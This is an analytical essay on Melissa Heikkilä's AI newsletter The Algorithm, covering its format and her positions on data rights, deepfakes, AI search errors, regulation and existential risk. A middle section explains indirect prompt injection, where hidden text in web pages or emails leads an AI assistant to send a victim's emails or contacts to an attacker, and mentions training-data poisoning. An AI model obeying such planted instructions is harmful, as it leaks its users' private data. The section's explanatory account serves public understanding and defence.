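# Melissa Heikkilä's AI newsletter The Algorithm: themes and editorial voice

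## What The Algorithm was and how an issue worked

The Algorithm is a weekly email newsletter on artificial intelligence (AI) from the American magazine MIT Technology Review. Melissa Heikkilä began writing it when the magazine relaunched it in late 2022, and she left for the Financial Times in January 2025. Each issue opened with a signed essay in which she reported or argued in the first person, followed by shorter items about other AI news. She gave opinions in both. During her first months on the newsletter, OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, which turned AI from a specialist subject into front-page news.

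Heikkilä came to the newsletter from political reporting. According to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, she had worked at the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat, as an assistant news editor at The Economist, and as a technology reporter and AI correspondent at Politico Europe. At Politico she covered AI policy from London and Brussels, according to Slush's *Melissa Heikkilä*, a conference speaker page. She joined MIT Technology Review in May 2022 and became the Financial Times's AI correspondent on 27 January 2025.

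### From subscriber perk to one of five

Karen Hao, a senior AI reporter at MIT Technology Review before Heikkilä, wrote an earlier version of The Algorithm. By 2019 it had been nominated for a Webby Award, an internet prize, in the email newsletter category. Webby Awards' *The Algorithm* (2019) credits Hao alone. Readers had to pay for the newsletter. In December 2020, MIT Technology Review's sign-up page, *Newsletters*, offered it on Fridays as a "Subscriber Exclusive" with the motto "Artificial intelligence, demystified". An undated MIT Technology Review subscription page listed it among the benefits of a $50-a-year subscription, with the line "No nonsense, no jargon."

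Hao, who wrote the newsletter before Heikkilä, was already interested in how AI affects people. Hao's staff page, MIT Technology Review's *Karen Hao*, describes her as covering the ethics and social impact of AI, along with its uses for social good. Some of what looks like Heikkilä's agenda may therefore be the magazine's.

In late 2022 the magazine brought The Algorithm back as one of five newsletters, each written by a reporter about their own beat. The fullest account of what the magazine wanted from them is its prize entry, reproduced by Online Journalism Awards (2023). The Algorithm came out on Mondays, followed by Zeyi Yang's China Report on Tuesdays, Casey Crownhart's The Spark (climate and energy) on Wednesdays, Jessica Hamzelou's The Checkup (health) on Thursdays, and Tate Ryan-Mosley's The Technocrat (technology policy) on Fridays. Heikkilä's task was to break stories and explain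 "the week's dramas" in AI. All five newsletters were "conversational and chatty", the magazine wrote, and together they had almost 400,000 subscribers.

The entry is a publisher's pitch to prize judges, so its claims call for some caution. It also misspells Heikkilä's surname. The subscriber figure has no breakdown, so nobody can tell how many people took The Algorithm, or whether a reader of three newsletters was counted once or three times. The remark about tone is more useful because the magazine explained that the newsletters were meant to let readers "form a relationship" with the journalists while drawing on the magazine's trusted name. The first person and the jokes were therefore a product decision across five newsletters as well as one writer's style. Hao's version had been a product to sell, but by November 2025, after Heikkilä had left, MIT Technology Review was using its "free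 newsletters" to attract readers, inviting anyone on the social network Bluesky to sign up.

### The issue of 13 December 2022

MIT Technology Review published this issue online two weeks after ChatGPT came out. More than half of it is the lead essay, which is about the sexualised portraits that the avatar app Lensa made of Heikkilä. Two regular sections follow, Deeper Learning and Bits and Bytes.

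Deeper Learning, whose name is a pun on the technique behind most modern AI, presents one further story at some length. In this issue it was Ryan-Mosley's story on how American police spend counterterrorism money. Four advocacy organisations (the Action Center on Race and Economy, LittleSis, MediaJustice and the Immigrant Defense Project) had reported that grants meant to prepare cities for terror attacks were paying for "massive purchases of surveillance technology". Heikkilä gives that finding in a sentence and then turns to an example. The Los Angeles Police Department used such funds to buy automated licence plate readers for at least $1.27 million, radio equipment for upwards of $24 million, data platforms from the company Palantir and software for watching social media. She connects the purchases to AI by noting that police often use Palantir's platforms for predictive policing. Her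 label for them, "AI-powered spytech", still overstates the role of AI, since by far the largest sum she lists went on radio equipment.

The next paragraph begins "Why this matters". Heikkilä writes that problematic technology ends up in policing with little or no oversight, and she adds an example unrelated to the federal terrorism grants. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, offers police departments free trials, so officers can use its product without a purchasing agreement or a line in the budget. The grants come with weaker transparency requirements than other public money. In both cases, the technology gets less scrutiny than an ordinary purchase would. The comparison is a good one, and it widens the story from one funding stream to procurement in general. Heikkilä also calls this a "growing pattern" that keeps citizens in the dark. Her two cases make the gap in oversight plausible,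 but they can't show that it is growing.

The item ends with a link to Ryan-Mosley's article. The layout does not separate Ryan-Mosley's judgements from Heikkilä's, and a reader who never clicked the link would have read a colleague's reporting and a conclusion about it in the same item.

Bits and Bytes is a smaller section that lists links, each with a headline, a few sentences and the name of the outlet. This issue has five, to stories in Wired, The New York Times, The Washington Post, Reuters and the Financial Times. Heikkilä had reported none of them and had perhaps forty words for each, but she could still comment by choosing what to link and by adding a line of her own.

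The New York Times link is the clearest example of the added line. Under a headline about whether people could trust the new chatbots, Heikkilä says almost nothing about the article and answers the question herself. She writes that people are amazed at how coherent ChatGPT is, but that much of what it produces is nonsense, and that large language models (the text-generating AI behind such chatbots) are "no more than confident bullshitters". She presents this as her own verdict, without attributing it to the Times or any researcher. It goes further than her point about nonsense, because "no more than" is a claim about everything the models can do. It also fits poorly with the next link, where she reports, from The Washington Post, that some people with learning difficulties find language models useful for expressing themselves, "despite the tech's flaws". Her judgement was about the chatbots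 of December 2022, and readers shouldn't apply it to today's.

Elsewhere in the list she leaves the criticism to others. The first link goes to a Wired opinion piece by two AI researchers, Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji, about ChatGPT and Meta's language model Galactica. Heikkilä quotes their complaint about "lackadaisical approaches to model release" and passes on their argument that a product isn't ready for wide release if it fails the people it is most likely to harm. She adds no comment of her own, but she put these two critics first in a week when ChatGPT was all over her social media feeds.

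The link on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, then still a draft, works in much the same way. EU countries had just agreed their position. Heikkilä mentions the agreement in one clause and uses the rest of the sentence for the objections that the position did not deal with companies' use of facial recognition in public places and watered down many safeguards. She correctly attributes these objections to "critics" but gives no government's reply. She had covered this subject for Politico, and a reader might have wanted to know which objections she found convincing.

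Heikkilä comments on the Financial Times story about start-up funding mostly through her choice of verb. She writes that venture capitalists think companies making generative AI, which produces text or images, are the hottest thing in technology, and that these investors are "throwing stacks of money at them". She gives no figures and doesn't argue that the money is ill spent, but the phrase makes the investors sound a little foolish.

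### Fourteen months later

An issue from February 2024 suggests that the format was fairly stable. *Finally, some good news on AI* (Heikkilä, 2024) went out to subscribers on Monday 12 February, with Heikkilä's name above the whole email and the greeting "Welcome back to The Algorithm!" MIT Technology Review put the same text on its website the next day, without the greeting, as *Why Big Tech’s watermarking plans are some welcome good news* (2024). The web headline names the topic for people who don't know the newsletter, which subscribers didn't need. The issue dated 13 December 2022 on the website also appeared on a Tuesday, so subscribers had probably read it a day earlier too.

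This issue has the same three parts in the same order. The lead essay goes through announcements that companies had made the week before about marking AI-generated images, and it contains no personal experiment or scoop. Meta would label such images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Google was joining the steering committee of C2PA, a technical standard that uses cryptography to record where a piece of content came from. OpenAI would add a visible label and a watermark in the metadata, the descriptive information stored with an image file.

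Heikkilä then explains how these measures fail. A screenshot doesn't preserve the metadata, and anyone can crop out a visible label. She has more hope for SynthID, Google's watermark, which changes pixels so that software can detect it but the eye can't, though she warns that no reliable method exists for video, audio or text. She still supports the measures, drawing on an interview with Henry Ajder, an expert on generative AI, who told her that the aim is to make deepfakes (convincing AI-made imitations, here mostly pornographic ones of real women) harder to create. Determined people will still make them, but fewer people will bother. Her own verdict is less enthusiastic than either headline suggests. She calls the announcements "extremely welcome" and better than a status quo of "next to nothing".

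Deeper Learning evidently allowed criticism without requiring it, and the item on Gemini keeps the same format as the one on police spending but is less critical. Heikkilä again summarises a colleague's story, this time Will Douglas Heaven's on Google's decision to put Gemini, its family of language models, into nearly all its products and to retire the name of its chatbot, Bard. The item has a label in the middle ("Bard is dead; long live Gemini") and a link at the end, but no passage on why the news matters. The nearest thing to analysis is a remark that Google hopes to catch up with OpenAI and overtake it. She calls the release the biggest mass-market AI launch yet, without a number to support it, and the headline offers to tell readers how to try the product. The result is close to a service announcement, though it sits directly under an essay in which she writes that the technology industry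 has a "really bad track record" of regulating itself.

Bits and Bytes again has five links, but two now go to MIT Technology Review's own stories. One is about a chatbot from the start-up Limbic that raised the number of patients referred for mental-health care in England, particularly from groups that seldom seek help. The other is about OK-Robot, a system that lets a robot tidy an unfamiliar room. Heikkilä summarises both hopefully and without criticism. The news may simply have been good, but she also had an obvious reason to be kind to her own magazine's reporting.

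She is sharper about two of the other three links. A feature in Time described how computer scientists at OpenAI were trying to align AI's behaviour with human values. Heikkilä calls this a technical problem and says the bigger question of whose values, and who decides, remains unanswered, which shifts the subject from engineering to power. A story in 404 Media covered users of the forum 4chan who use AI to put clothes on photographs of women and erase their tattoos. Her summary begins "Ugh" and ends by suggesting that everyone just leave women alone. The remaining link, from The Wall Street Journal, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more chipmaking capacity, and Heikkilä gives the sum without comment.

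Both lists end with a story related to the issue's opening topic. The 4chan story comes last in an issue that opened with deepfake pornography. The last story in the December 2022 list, about investors, mentioned Stability AI, whose image model Stable Diffusion had produced Lensa's portraits of Heikkilä. She doesn't point out either connection, and two issues are too few to call it a habit.

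## Harm to ordinary people and the duty of companies to answer for it

Lensa turned Heikkilä's face into sexualised portraits in December 2022, and her face was again the starting point for an issue sixteen months later. In between, she wrote about several other kinds of personal data, and her argument changed little. She argues that companies build AI systems from people's pictures, words and voices, that those people have little say in it, and that the companies are responsible for what their systems do. She makes this argument most fully in April 2024.

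### The deepfake issue of April 2024

That month Heikkilä went to a studio in East London, where the start-up Synthesia made a video clone of her with her own looks, voice and intonation. Heikkilä (2024) described the visit at length in *An AI startup made a hyperrealistic deepfake of me*, but she gives it only a paragraph in the newsletter's lead essay, MIT Technology Review's *My deepfake shows how valuable our data is*. There she calls the clone "mind-blowing" and says it could easily fool someone who doesn't know her well. That claim is fairly modest, and she reports no test of it on anyone. She then makes the much larger claim that it will soon be very difficult to tell what is real, in a year with a record number of elections.

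Heikkilä is less worried about people believing fakes than about people ceasing to believe anything. Researchers call the result the "liar's dividend". A politician caught on a genuine recording can say that AI made it, and a public used to good fakes may let the matter drop. She gives no example of a politician who got away with this. She also doesn't consider that, if general suspicion is the danger, an essay telling readers that deepfakes are now "really good" adds a little to it.

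Later evidence supports part of this. In *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say*, Varoufakis (2026), an economist and former Greek finance minister, describes hundreds of videos that use his face and a synthetic version of his voice. He never went to a studio to be recorded for them, and his account shows how extensively a well-known person can be copied without his agreement. It is much weaker evidence for the liar's dividend, because he complains about fakes that viewers might take for real, while Heikkilä feared that viewers would take real footage for fake.

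Varoufakis also connects his face to the question of ownership, and for a while consoled himself with the theory that under "technofeudalism", his name for the rule of the big platforms, "we own nothing". Heikkilä raises a similar concern in more practical terms. Her MIT Technology Review essay asks what happens to people's data after they give it to an AI company, starting with Synthesia, which had just filmed her. The company told her that it doesn't sell actors' or customers' data, though it releases some for academic research. It uses an actor's avatar for three years, then asks whether the actor wants to renew. If not, it deletes the data.

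The essay treats these terms as the good example, and Heikkilä largely takes the company's word for them. She doesn't ask what happens to recordings that researchers already hold, or whether deletion extends to models trained on the footage. Her bad example is Meta. Her colleague Eileen Guo had reported that companies such as Meta license actors' faces and expressions on terms that let them use the material however they want. The actors get a small upfront fee, and the companies can train AI on their likenesses in perpetuity without their knowledge. The essay includes no reply from Meta. The actors did sign agreements, so the objection has to be that their consent means little when nobody can know what it will cover in ten years.

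Carl Öhman, an assistant professor at Uppsala University who studies the data that dead people leave online, gives Heikkilä a better argument. He says contracts don't apply once a person has died, and Facebook will probably host a couple of billion dead people's profiles within the next few decades. Dead users don't click on ads but still take up server space, so a company has a reason to find another use for their data. It could train new models on the data or use it to draw conclusions about their descendants. The data can also outlast the company. Buyers have traded MySpace's data several times since the site collapsed, and Öhman thinks something similar may happen to Synthesia, X or TikTok. This weakens Synthesia's assurances more than anything Heikkilä says about them directly, because a new owner would decide whether to keep the company's promise to delete data.

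Most people whose words end up in a language model never had a contract, because developers scrape the web indiscriminately. Heikkilä's own evidence here is rather thin. A couple of years earlier, she had tested what information GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, would produce about her. It struggled, but it gave her personal information about Mat Honan, the magazine's editor in chief. She doesn't say what the information was, and the editor of a well-known magazine has a larger public record than most people. She explains more convincingly why companies want the material. They were running out of free, well-written text and racing to strike deals with publishers. Someone with twelve years of Facebook posts can't bargain over them the way a publisher can bargain over its archive.

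Öhman argues that exclusive access to good data helps large corporations keep their monopolies, which harms everyone, including people who have nothing to hide or don't mind their data being used. This is the strongest point in the essay because it doesn't depend on anyone feeling violated. The problem needs a remedy aimed at companies, but Heikkilä doesn't offer one. She passes on Öhman's view that society needs to grapple with the problem, mentions that Synthesia will delete her avatar, and decides to purge her "cringeworthy" old photos from social media. Purging them wouldn't weaken a monopoly or remove copies that somebody has already taken.

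### Wrong answers and hidden instructions

Two issues from early 2023 are about people who use AI products. In February, soon after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, users found it giving incorrect or nonsensical answers, including conspiracy theories. Scientists spotted a factual error in Google's advertisement for its own chatbot, Bard, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. In MIT Technology Review's *Why You Should Not Trust AI Search Engines* (2023), Heikkilä blames the companies for combining language models with web search, where getting the facts right matters most. She writes that the failures surprised "precisely no one who has been paying attention", which implies that Microsoft and Google should have foreseen them.

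The advice held up well. Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, reported a Columbia University study that tested how such tools cite their sources and found them wrong more than half the time. A year later, London Freelance Branch's *Do not fall for 'AI summaries'* cited a study for The New York Times that put the error rate of Google's AI summaries at around one in ten. The two figures aren't comparable, because citing a source correctly and answering a question correctly are different tasks. An error rate of one in ten would probably be a great improvement on Bing's first weeks, although nobody measured Bing's rate then. It still means a very large number of wrong answers on a service as busy as Google, and readers have no easy way to tell which ones are wrong.

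The April 2023 issue is about indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction for an AI model in a web page or an email, for instance as white text on a white background. When a victim's AI assistant reads the page or email, it follows the instruction. It might send the attacker the victim's emails or contact list, or forward the hidden instruction to everyone on that list. KnowBe4's *We are hurtling toward a glitchy, spammy, scammy, AI-powered internet* quotes Heikkilä as calling this "stupidly easy" and saying that there are "no known fixes".

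Heikkilä was writing just after OpenAI had allowed other companies to build ChatGPT into products that browse the internet. Start-ups were already using it for assistants that book flights and fill in calendars. *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), the article she wrote for MIT Technology Review alongside the issue, quotes Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, who expected "pretty much a disaster" for security and privacy. Criminals would carry out the attacks, but Heikkilä puts much of the responsibility on technology companies. As Tech Newsday's *The risks of AI language models and how they can be misused* (2023) summarises her case, they were building deeply flawed models into all sorts of products without considering the risks.

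Tech Newsday relays a second warning, that Tramèr's team had found it cheap and easy to "poison" a data set by planting content online for AI developers to scrape, which could change how a model behaves long afterwards. This connects the scams to the argument about data, since a company that collects everybody's words without asking also collects whatever an attacker has planted. The example that follows is a poor one, because it attributes ChatGPT's leak of users' chat histories in March 2023 to a bug scraped from an open-source data set. OpenAI traced the leak to a fault in an open-source software library, which had nothing to do with training data.

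Since Heikkilä had said no fix existed, she had little to recommend beyond holding such products back. KnowBe4, which sells security training, quoted her and concluded that employers should train their staff more, which puts the work on the people she thought the companies behind these products were exposing to harm.

How much of this came true depends on the kind of attack. Spam changed quickly. By April 2025 language models were writing at least half of all spam emails, according to Barracuda (2026), although the company sells email protection and the figure doesn't show how many people fell for the spam. Hidden instructions spread more slowly. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that in 2026 researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint found them on real web pages. Google had searched a collection of two to three billion pages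 a month. A few of the instructions told AI agents to send out passwords and login keys, but the researchers, who hadn't looked at social media, saw no significant number of advanced attacks and concluded that criminals weren't yet using the technique at scale, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Heikkilä was right about the weakness, but three years later the disaster she predicted had not yet happened.

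### Opening the model and spoiling the data

Heikkilä also praised Meta, in *It's high time for more AI transparency* (24 July 2023), for letting anyone download and modify its language model Llama 2. She criticised OpenAI, which sold access to GPT-4 but kept its workings secret. The people at risk are developers and the businesses that depend on them. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Heikkilä that products built around one version of OpenAI's models could "100%" break when OpenAI adjusted the model. Luccioni said companies are supposed to tell customers when they change a product, and that closed models lack this accountability.

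The essay responded to a paper from Stanford and Berkeley that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 doing worse on mathematics, code and other tasks than a couple of months before. Heikkilä reports it carefully, noting that it hadn't been peer reviewed and including an objection from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. He thought "quirks" of the evaluation were a more likely explanation than worse models, and that OpenAI's adjustments had merely stopped some old ways of phrasing a request from working. Heikkilä then fairly uses his objection to support her own argument, since a developer whose product fails overnight doesn't much care whether the model got worse or only changed.

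She is less careful about Meta. She says that it "isn't doing this for charity", and Ahmad Al-Dahle, the vice president in charge of its generative AI, told her that Meta would use what outsiders learned to improve its models. But the essay includes no reply from OpenAI, and its only outside source on the merits of openness is Luccioni, whose employer runs the main website for sharing open models. Heikkilä also writes that Meta has shared the "entire recipe", in which she includes the training method, the hardware, the labelling of data and the measures against harm. Her list leaves out the training data itself, which people would need to see to find out whether their own words were in it.

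Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* finds that Llama 2 did not meet the open-source standard, warns of "open washing", and calls for rules that force companies to disclose training data. That is the better position, judging by what Heikkilä herself wrote about data nine months later. Meta's kind of openness gave developers more control but did little for people whose posts the company had used.

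In October 2023 Heikkilä wrote about artists who were angry that companies scraped their work to train image models. They had stopped waiting for disclosure, and the remedy she described was software. According to Scientific American, artists began emailing the University of Chicago computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng in 2022 to ask whether Fawkes, the pair's tool for protecting photographs from facial recognition, could also protect an artist's style. It couldn't, so the researchers developed Glaze and Nightshade. Both make small changes to an image before the artist posts it. Glaze misleads a model about the style, and Nightshade corrupts what the model learns. Nightshade is a form of data poisoning, which Heikkilä had described in April as a danger to the public, but she sympathised with the artists it was meant to help.

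It is the most concrete remedy in any of these issues, and the only one that has consequences for the companies if they carry on as before. Scientific American found that the tools reassured some artists, but experts warned that they would not protect livelihoods in the long term. Artists also have to treat every picture themselves, and the tools can't help with work that companies have already collected.

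### Chatbot companions, November 2025

Ten months after moving to the Financial Times, Heikkilä returned to the subject in The State of AI, a newsletter produced jointly by her new employer and MIT Technology Review. She and Guo, whose reporting on actors' licences she had used in April 2024, discussed companion chatbots, which people treat as friends, partners or therapists. They warned that companies could use what users confide for advertising, and that new laws on companions did not address privacy. Heikkilä's earlier argument needed some adjusting, since nobody scrapes these conversations from the web and users type them in willingly, often because the chatbot seems to care.

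Research on the apps supports the worry. *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, Browning's April 2026 law journal article, cites studies that rank companion apps among the worst for tracking users and sharing their data with advertisers. The apps need a good deal of personal material to work, including users' preferences, habits and sometimes pictures. The forecast about advertising is harder to judge. This Week in NLP noted that by July 2026 OpenAI was running advertisements in ChatGPT, had added "custom audiences" for advertisers and was expanding the service in Japan and South Korea. The business that Heikkilä and Guo feared therefore exists, but "custom audiences" usually means that advertisers bring their own customer lists, which is very different from targeting users based on what they confide to a chatbot.

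They were largely right about the law. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy profession's main association, counts dozens of state chatbot bills that deal with safety and finds privacy language less common, with a similar pattern in Congress. One federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors. Legislators understandably put safety first, because its harms are easier to picture. Browning (2026) opens with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef with cognitive problems, who packed a bag in March 2025 and left home to meet a young woman he knew only online, who was in fact a Meta chatbot. A leaked or resold conversation may not harm the user until years later, and the user may never learn of it. Privacy rules are also harder to draft, because a chatbot may have several systems nested inside one another, and IAPP warns that a law covering only what users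 type and what they get back could miss some of the risks.

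## Regulation, existential risk and hype

In *People shouldn't pay such a high price for calling out AI harms* (2023), the issue of 30 October, Heikkilä argued that governments hurrying to write rules for AI had the wrong dangers in mind. That week the White House published an executive order on AI, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI companies, and the British government was about to host an AI Safety Summit. Heikkilä took these events as a sign that existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, was taking over public debate.

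### What speaking up costs

Heikkilä argues that a narrative about existential risk, "pushed by Silicon Valley", is becoming dominant, and that fixing hypothetical future harms takes attention from "the very real harms AI is causing today". She says that the people who point out those present harms suffer in their health and are attacked by powerful companies, and that everybody loses if they fall silent.

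The week's events only partly support the opening claim. Heikkilä writes that the executive order aimed to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and that governments wanted to minimise "harms and risks". Those phrases could refer to biased hiring tools as well as a rogue superintelligence. The summit is better evidence, and so is her remark that the loudest voices had caught the attention of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article that takes existential risk seriously, also notes that the question had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Politicians were clearly talking about extinction, but Heikkilä doesn't show that they were talking less about other issues.

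Heikkilä gave existential risk the best slot after her own essay in the same week that she complained about the attention it was getting. The Deeper Learning section covered Will Douglas Heaven's exclusive interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted to work out how to stop an artificial superintelligence from going rogue. Heikkilä kept her distance from his views, calling superintelligence hypothetical, crediting him with "the certainty of a true believer" and introducing his other opinions with "It gets wilder".

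Heikkilä relies on Joy Buolamwini for the claim about attention. Buolamwini's research on bias in facial recognition led IBM, Google and Microsoft to change their systems and back away from selling them to police. Heikkilä quotes her memoir, *Unmasking AI*, which argues that existing systems that do demonstrated harm are "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real". The line is well put, but the argument is weak because a harm that has already happened is not necessarily larger than one that might happen. Sentience is also irrelevant, since a system could escape human control without feeling anything.

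Heikkilä has better evidence for what critics go through. Buolamwini had to fend off Amazon's public attacks on her research, which were plainly a consequence of speaking up. She also describes checking herself into an emergency room with severe exhaustion while she was campaigning, building up her non-profit, the Algorithmic Justice League, attending congressional hearings and writing a doctoral thesis at MIT. Heikkilä attributes the exhaustion to trying to do too many things at once, which is a different problem from intimidation.

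The essay refers readers to an article from a year earlier that raises the same difficulty, *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (Heikkilä, 2022). It begins with Margaret Mitchell, the founder and co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, who started having regular breakdowns and took medical leave. Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, told Heikkilä that burnout was becoming more common in responsible-AI teams, which work to find and reduce the harm a company's products might do. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran such a team at Twitter, said, "It almost feels like you can't take a break." IAPP's summary, *Burnout high among responsible AI teams* (2022), quotes this remark and adds that some employers were offering extra pay and mental-health support.

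These people had too much draining work and too little help. A company could treat them this way out of neglect, without meaning to silence them. Mitchell would have been a better example of retaliation. Google fired her in February 2021 after she criticised its treatment of her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, though Google said she had broken its security rules. None of this depends on existential risk. Amazon attacked Buolamwini over facial recognition, and would presumably have done so even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

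### Does extinction crowd out other worries?

A month before that essay, Heikkilä had presented the other side in a September 2023 issue, an interview with Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. In March that year the institute had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no company paused. Tegmark told Heikkilä that the letter's main purpose was to let people voice such fears without ridicule, and that it had succeeded. He wanted governments to force a pause on everyone, since a company that stopped alone would lose to its competitors. He said the aim was to move the "Overton window", the range of opinions that respectable people can express. Heikkilä used the same term in her October essay, when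 she worried about who was moving the window.

If Tegmark is right, the two causes need not compete, because a law strong enough to stop a company from training a dangerous model would also give governments power over its other products. His colleague Anthony Aguirre goes further. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) lists misinformation, digital impersonation and mass unemployment alongside biological weapons. He complains that companies face almost no legal liability when people use their systems to hurt others, and his example is deepfake pornography, one of Heikkilä's own subjects. He also accuses the big companies of "aggressively lobbying against regulation", which doesn't fit well with the idea that Silicon Valley is behind the whole narrative, although industry executives did sign the letter. Still, listing present harms in an anniversary article takes little effort. Aguirre shows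 that the two sets of demands are compatible, but he doesn't show that anyone divides money or time fairly between them.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments on how such narratives affect public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they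 would matter.

The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about present harms, which rose slightly in the first study, by 0.18, though that effect was weaker in the third. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

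One result does give Heikkilä's view some support. In the second study, the catastrophe headlines lowered people's estimate of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The larger third study found an effect of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero, so the earlier result is weak evidence.

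The experiments are strong evidence against a simple version of Heikkilä's claim, in which hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or fake images. They are weaker evidence about lawmakers, whose attention was her main concern. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions and a regulator has a fixed number of staff. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas she was describing a year of public debate. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which leaves open that it sometimes might.

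People who campaign about extinction have a selfish reason to talk about present harms anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for the Seismic Foundation and other organisations interested in AI policy, report that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained public mobilisation. Their evidence, which includes tests of actual messages, shows that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Heikkilä's fear about public debate therefore looks mistaken. Her fear about governments is more plausible, but she supported it with a week's headlines rather than the evidence it needed from budgets or agendas.

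### Promises and laws

Heikkilä and the people behind the pause letter largely agree on what to do about the companies. Aguirre writes that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside". Reporting the G7 agreement in October 2023, Heikkilä calls it a "(voluntary)" code of conduct, and the brackets suggest she doubts that a voluntary code is enough.

Heikkilä returned to voluntary promises in July 2024, in an article for the magazine that was longer and more formal than a newsletter essay. A year earlier, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made commitments to the White House on testing, transparency and research into risks. She asked the companies what they had done since. She found some welcome progress, particularly in watermarking and in testing models for weaknesses before release, but nothing that could replace a law, which Congress still hadn't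 passed. Asking companies to report on themselves is a lenient test, but a separate check reached a similar conclusion. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* notes that President Biden had called the commitments "real" and "concrete", and describes the companies' record as "patchy".

Heikkilä had more faith in the European Union's AI Act. In January 2023 she introduced the draft to newsletter readers under the friendly headline *The EU wants to regulate your favorite AI tools* (MIT Technology Review, 2023). Negotiators had reached a deal by the issue of 11 December that year. In *Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act*, Heikkilä (2023) greets it with "It's done. It's over", after nearly 40 hours of final talks. She approves of the strict rules for "high risk" systems in areas such as health care, education and border surveillance.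 Companies would have to reduce risks, use high-quality data, keep better documentation and have humans oversee the systems. She calls the Act "a major deal" because it would bring rules and means of enforcement to an industry that was "currently a Wild West".

That last phrase exaggerates, since European data protection and discrimination law already applied to AI companies. The email's only hint of criticism is the remark that most uses of AI, including recommender systems and spam filters, would get "a free pass". In October Heikkilä had quoted Buolamwini complaining that society gave companies a free pass. Spam filters don't need a strict law, but recommender systems decide what billions of people see, and Heikkilä could have said whether she objected to leaving them out. She explained her doubts more fully in a separate article linked from the email, noting that AI companies had kept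 a lot of room for manoeuvre and that national security was exempt. When the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, she again welcomed it and again pointed out that police could still use facial recognition in public places to fight serious crime.

As of December 2026, much of what she praised has yet to take effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The EU gained powers over the most advanced models on 2 August, but the unit that evaluates them has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

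Other parts of the Act have moved closer to Heikkilä's concerns. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A grace period ended the same day, so companies whose generative AI was on the market before August must now add machine-readable marks to its output. In February 2024 Heikkilä had been grateful when a few companies volunteered to do something similar. Enforcement is again the weak point. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for applying the ban.

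### Boring AI and Q*

Heikkilä's impatience with hype, like her support for regulation, comes from concern about the harm AI can do. She thinks inflated claims encourage people to use it where its mistakes do the most damage. *Why we should all be rooting for boring AI*, her lead essay on the subject from late summer 2023, discusses a task force on generative AI that the US Department of Defense had set up. The department hoped to use the technology in intelligence, in planning operations and in administration. Heikkilä thought the first two were a bad idea because language models were unpredictable, insecure and inclined to make things up. If one contributed to a deadly accident, it might also be impossible to say who was responsible. She preferred to see AI take over tedious work in spreadsheets, email and word processing, where its mistakes would not be deadly.

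The principle is sensible, but email was a poor example of a boring use, given Heikkilä's own warning that April about hidden instructions. Such instructions could make an assistant with access to someone's inbox forward its contents to a stranger.

In November 2023 Heikkilä covered the rumours about why OpenAI's board had just dismissed Sam Altman. She wrote that "the rumor mill has been in overdrive" (quoted from a copy of her article at OODA Loop). Reuters and The Information reported that OpenAI researchers had built a model called Q* (pronounced "Q star") that could do grade-school mathematics, and that the discovery had alarmed some staff. A few people at the company thought it might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI smarter than humans. OpenAI declined to comment.

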